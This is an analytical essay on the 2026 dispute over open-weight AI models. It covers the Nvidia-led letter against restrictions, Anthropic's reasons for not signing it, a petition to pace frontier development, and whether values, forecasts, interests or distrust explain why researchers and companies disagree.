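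EleutherAI opposed restrictions on weights, but it worked with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, on filtering dangerous biology out of training data. Both had a reason to want the experiment to succeed, since a filtered model would be easier to publish and harder to misuse. The paper by Casper and colleagues is a similar case, with signatories from both sides.

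This fits what the framework's creators expected. According to Weible and Nohrstedt, they thought opponents learn most from each other in a respected forum with professional rules, when the conflict is serious enough to interest people but not so bitter that they refuse to reconsider. They also expected more learning on questions about nature, where controlled experiments are possible, than on questions about politics. An experiment can test whether a model can relearn virology after filtering, but it can't settle whether Meta should be liable for what strangers do with its models. The cooperation has therefore narrowed the factual dispute a little without bringing the two policy positions together, and EleutherAI still campaigns against restrictions.

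Companies have changed their positions much more. Since 2024, Meta has moved away from open weights and then part of the way back. In July 2026, OpenAI was reportedly warning policymakers about powerful open models, and within days it signed a letter against restricting them.

Mozilla and EleutherAI have been far steadier in their support for openness, and both signed the same letter. This fits the prediction about causes and material interests. A company can treat openness as a strategy and change it when the market changes. A charity that has told its supporters for years that openness is good would lose many of them if it did the same. But this steadiness doesn't prove that openness is a core value for these organisations, because their reputations and funding also depend on their position.

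### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The letter was a response to the Chinese model Kimi K3. Speculation was growing that the Trump administration might restrict open models, Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. One idea was to ban Chinese models, partly to prevent a crippling cyberattack, according to Forlini (2026) in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. On 24 July, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X.

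The list of signatories grew so fast that reports differ on whether OpenAI signed. The launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Mozilla, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) was therefore correct at the time. Altman had not signed either, but Yang's *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* reports that he welcomed Huang's post and said he hoped America would win in both open and proprietary AI.

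OpenAI had signed the letter by Saturday 25 July, within about a day of its launch. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories that day, including OpenAI, and TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* also reported that OpenAI had signed. Google had joined by Monday. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists more than 270 companies and organisations as of 3 August, including EleutherAI and Amazon but not Anthropic.

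The signatories repeated much of Mozilla's 2023 case and asked the government for more computing power for researchers and start-ups. They defended distillation, but accepted that companies may have a legal complaint when someone unlawfully extracts value from a closed model. They discussed cyberattacks at length but did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

The list is strong evidence against the idea that fear of extinction determines a person's view of open weights. Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and two senior Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, signed the extinction statement in 2023. Three years later, all three companies signed the letter. A company's signature does not show what its executives privately believe, but evidently none of the companies considered the two positions incompatible.

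Nobody's stated reasons convinced Forlini. She thought some of the concern was probably genuine, but that everyone opposing a ban had a business interest in doing so. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, could get cheaper models. OpenAI had just had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and the government had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. OpenAI may well have feared Kimi K3 less than officials deciding which models a company can offer.

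### Anthropic's answer

Three days after the launch, Amodei explained in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* why the company had not signed the letter. He agreed with much of it, including its claims that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He thought banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect his own business and do almost nothing for safety, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

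Amodei most feared that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. Publishing weights has little to do with that, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He therefore wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and stop companies from copying American models on an industrial scale. His second concern was misuse and badly aligned models, for which he proposed compulsory safety tests.

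He rejected the letter's claim about attackers and defenders, and also doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Both are factual questions, and he wanted testing to settle them.

The statement did not win over his critics. In August, Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported Sacks's repeated charge that Anthropic was using fear of AI to get rules that only it could easily follow. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that Anthropic and OpenAI are not always far apart intellectually or commercially, but that Anthropic is more willing to be confrontational.

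On 28 July, the day after Amodei's statement, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures by early August. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. Within a week, OpenAI had opposed early restrictions on open weights and its chief scientist had asked for the means to slow the most advanced research. These positions are compatible, since someone can want current models to be free to download and also want companies to develop future models more slowly.

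### The conditions in both sides' texts

People on both sides have written conditions into nearly everything they signed. Mozilla's signatories denied only that proprietary control was "the only path" to safety, and they warned against "the wrong kind of regulation", which implies there is a right kind. Seger and colleagues wanted some weights kept private "at least initially". Bengio granted in 2024 that open release might do more good than harm for now. The 2026 signatories opposed "premature restrictions", and Amodei praised open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities".

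If both sides mean what they say, they hardly disagree. They would keep harmless models open and dangerous ones closed, and have governments wait for evidence and then act on it.

A condition means little, however, unless the people who set it say what would satisfy it. The signatories of July 2026 did not explain when a restriction would stop being premature, so a company that signed could oppose every restriction indefinitely. Amodei did not say how dangerous a capability must be before he would oppose a release, and as Alexander points out, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Under a strict reading of Amodei's phrase, he might soon oppose the release of every leading open model without calling for a ban.

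EleutherAI at least gave a number in 2021, when it said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters. NTIA did better in 2024 by planning to choose warning signs in advance and decide what level of each would call for action, since a condition of that kind can bind whoever states it.

The texts of July 2026 also suggest a possible compromise and an obstacle to it. The letter's signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and Amodei wanted rigorous tests before release. Both seem to demand evidence, but a laboratory test can show only that a model could help someone do harm, and a harm that has already happened may involve thousands of victims and weights that nobody can recall. The signatories would have to say whether a bad test result counts as demonstrating harm. If they said yes, much of their disagreement with Anthropic would be about how to run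 the tests.

### Did the safety organisations stay neutral?

Alexander's essay describes the conflict differently, with the safety movement barely taking part. He writes that most AI safety organisations have been "quietly neutral" about open weights, and that he knows of none that makes the subject central to its campaigning. A few have proposed policies incompatible with open weights, but they treat this as collateral damage. He thinks supporters of open weights looked for an opponent and settled on the safety movement because nobody else had taken that role.

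Openness advocates faced real opposition in 2023 and 2024 from catastrophic-risk campaigners and groups that objected to at least some open releases. Elmore's protest targeted Meta's releases, MIRI and the Center for AI Policy asked the US government to prevent dangerous releases, and the Centre for Future Generations proposed a ban on open-sourcing high-risk systems.

Alexander's account fits 2026 much better. The protesters in San Francisco that March demanded a general pause. PauseAI's treaty matches his description of collateral damage, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat open and closed developers alike. He also admits that he is not fully up to date on every organisation.

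He prefers to wait until after a first small disaster, partly for tactical reasons. He expects open weights to prove unsustainable in the long run. But their supporters are strong and "totally convinced of the righteousness of their cause", so a campaign against them now would use up all the safety movement's goodwill and fail anyway. A person who thinks like this has changed a secondary belief about when to fight. If the disaster came, he would expect a ban, and some organisations that are quiet today would probably support it.

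His other reason, which matters more for the question of values, is that he thinks the openness advocates "have a point". If AI becomes central to everyone's life, owning a model could be the difference between living as a free farmer and as a company's serf. He writes that there are other ways to stay free, but they are fewer and harder. His fear is almost exactly LeCun's, even though he expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous. He thinks the safety movement owes the advocates a chance to prove him wrong.

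### Values, forecasts, interests and distrust

People have attributed the split to conflicting values, different forecasts, money and distrust. The best way to compare these explanations is to find people who are alike in most respects and see what still divides them.

LeCun and Bengio both say they fear a few companies controlling AI, and they had worked in the same open scientific culture for decades. They disagreed about whether anyone could lose control of a powerful system. This suggests that the split comes from different forecasts rather than different values. Alexander and Greenblatt are further evidence, since both hold the safety movement's values and neither wants to campaign against open weights. Some differences in values remain. MIRI objects to developers imposing extreme risks on people who have not agreed to them, and it would probably object even if the risk were quite small.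 Howard would probably object to requiring a licence for ordinary computing even if it saved some lives. But few people in this dispute have had to choose between such principles while agreeing on the facts.

OpenAI and Anthropic are a good test of whether material interests explain companies' positions. Both earn their money from closed models, both had reason to fear Kimi K3, and the chief executives of both signed the extinction statement, but only OpenAI signed the letter. Commercial interests do not explain this difference, because both companies feared government interference, which was a reason to sign, and wanted protection from competitors, which was a reason not to. Interests better explain how easily companies change their positions. Within about three years, Meta supported openness, became careful about it and then supported it again, and neither its values nor the evidence of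 danger could plausibly have changed that quickly.

Interests explain very little about the researchers, as the disagreement between Bengio and EleutherAI over SB 1047 showed.

Judging by these comparisons, distrust seems to matter more than its critics allow, because it makes every other disagreement harder to settle. Sacks kept accusing Amodei of regulatory capture even after Amodei wrote that he had never wanted a ban. Openness advocates suspected the whole safety movement of plotting against them while, by Alexander's account, most of it was keeping quiet. All of this looks like the devil shift. Some of the distrust is reasonable, though. OpenAI reportedly warned officials about open models and signed a letter defending them in the same week, which would make anyone hesitate to strike a long-term bargain with it.

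Researchers therefore disagree mostly because their forecasts differ, while companies have changed position mostly because of their interests. Distrust helps explain why people whose written conditions nearly match have not agreed on a rule. Values seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement, but this is uncertain because nobody has yet had to face a case in which the danger was beyond dispute.

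A test by people whom Mozilla and MIRI had chosen together would help show whether either group's position is negotiable. Suppose the testers found that an open model, with its safeguards removed, let ordinary biology graduates make a pandemic virus. If Mozilla then agreed that the developer should withhold the weights, its position would have been negotiable all along. If it still wanted them published, the disagreement would be about values. The same would be true if the testers found that the model did not give graduates this ability and MIRI still wanted the weights withheld.
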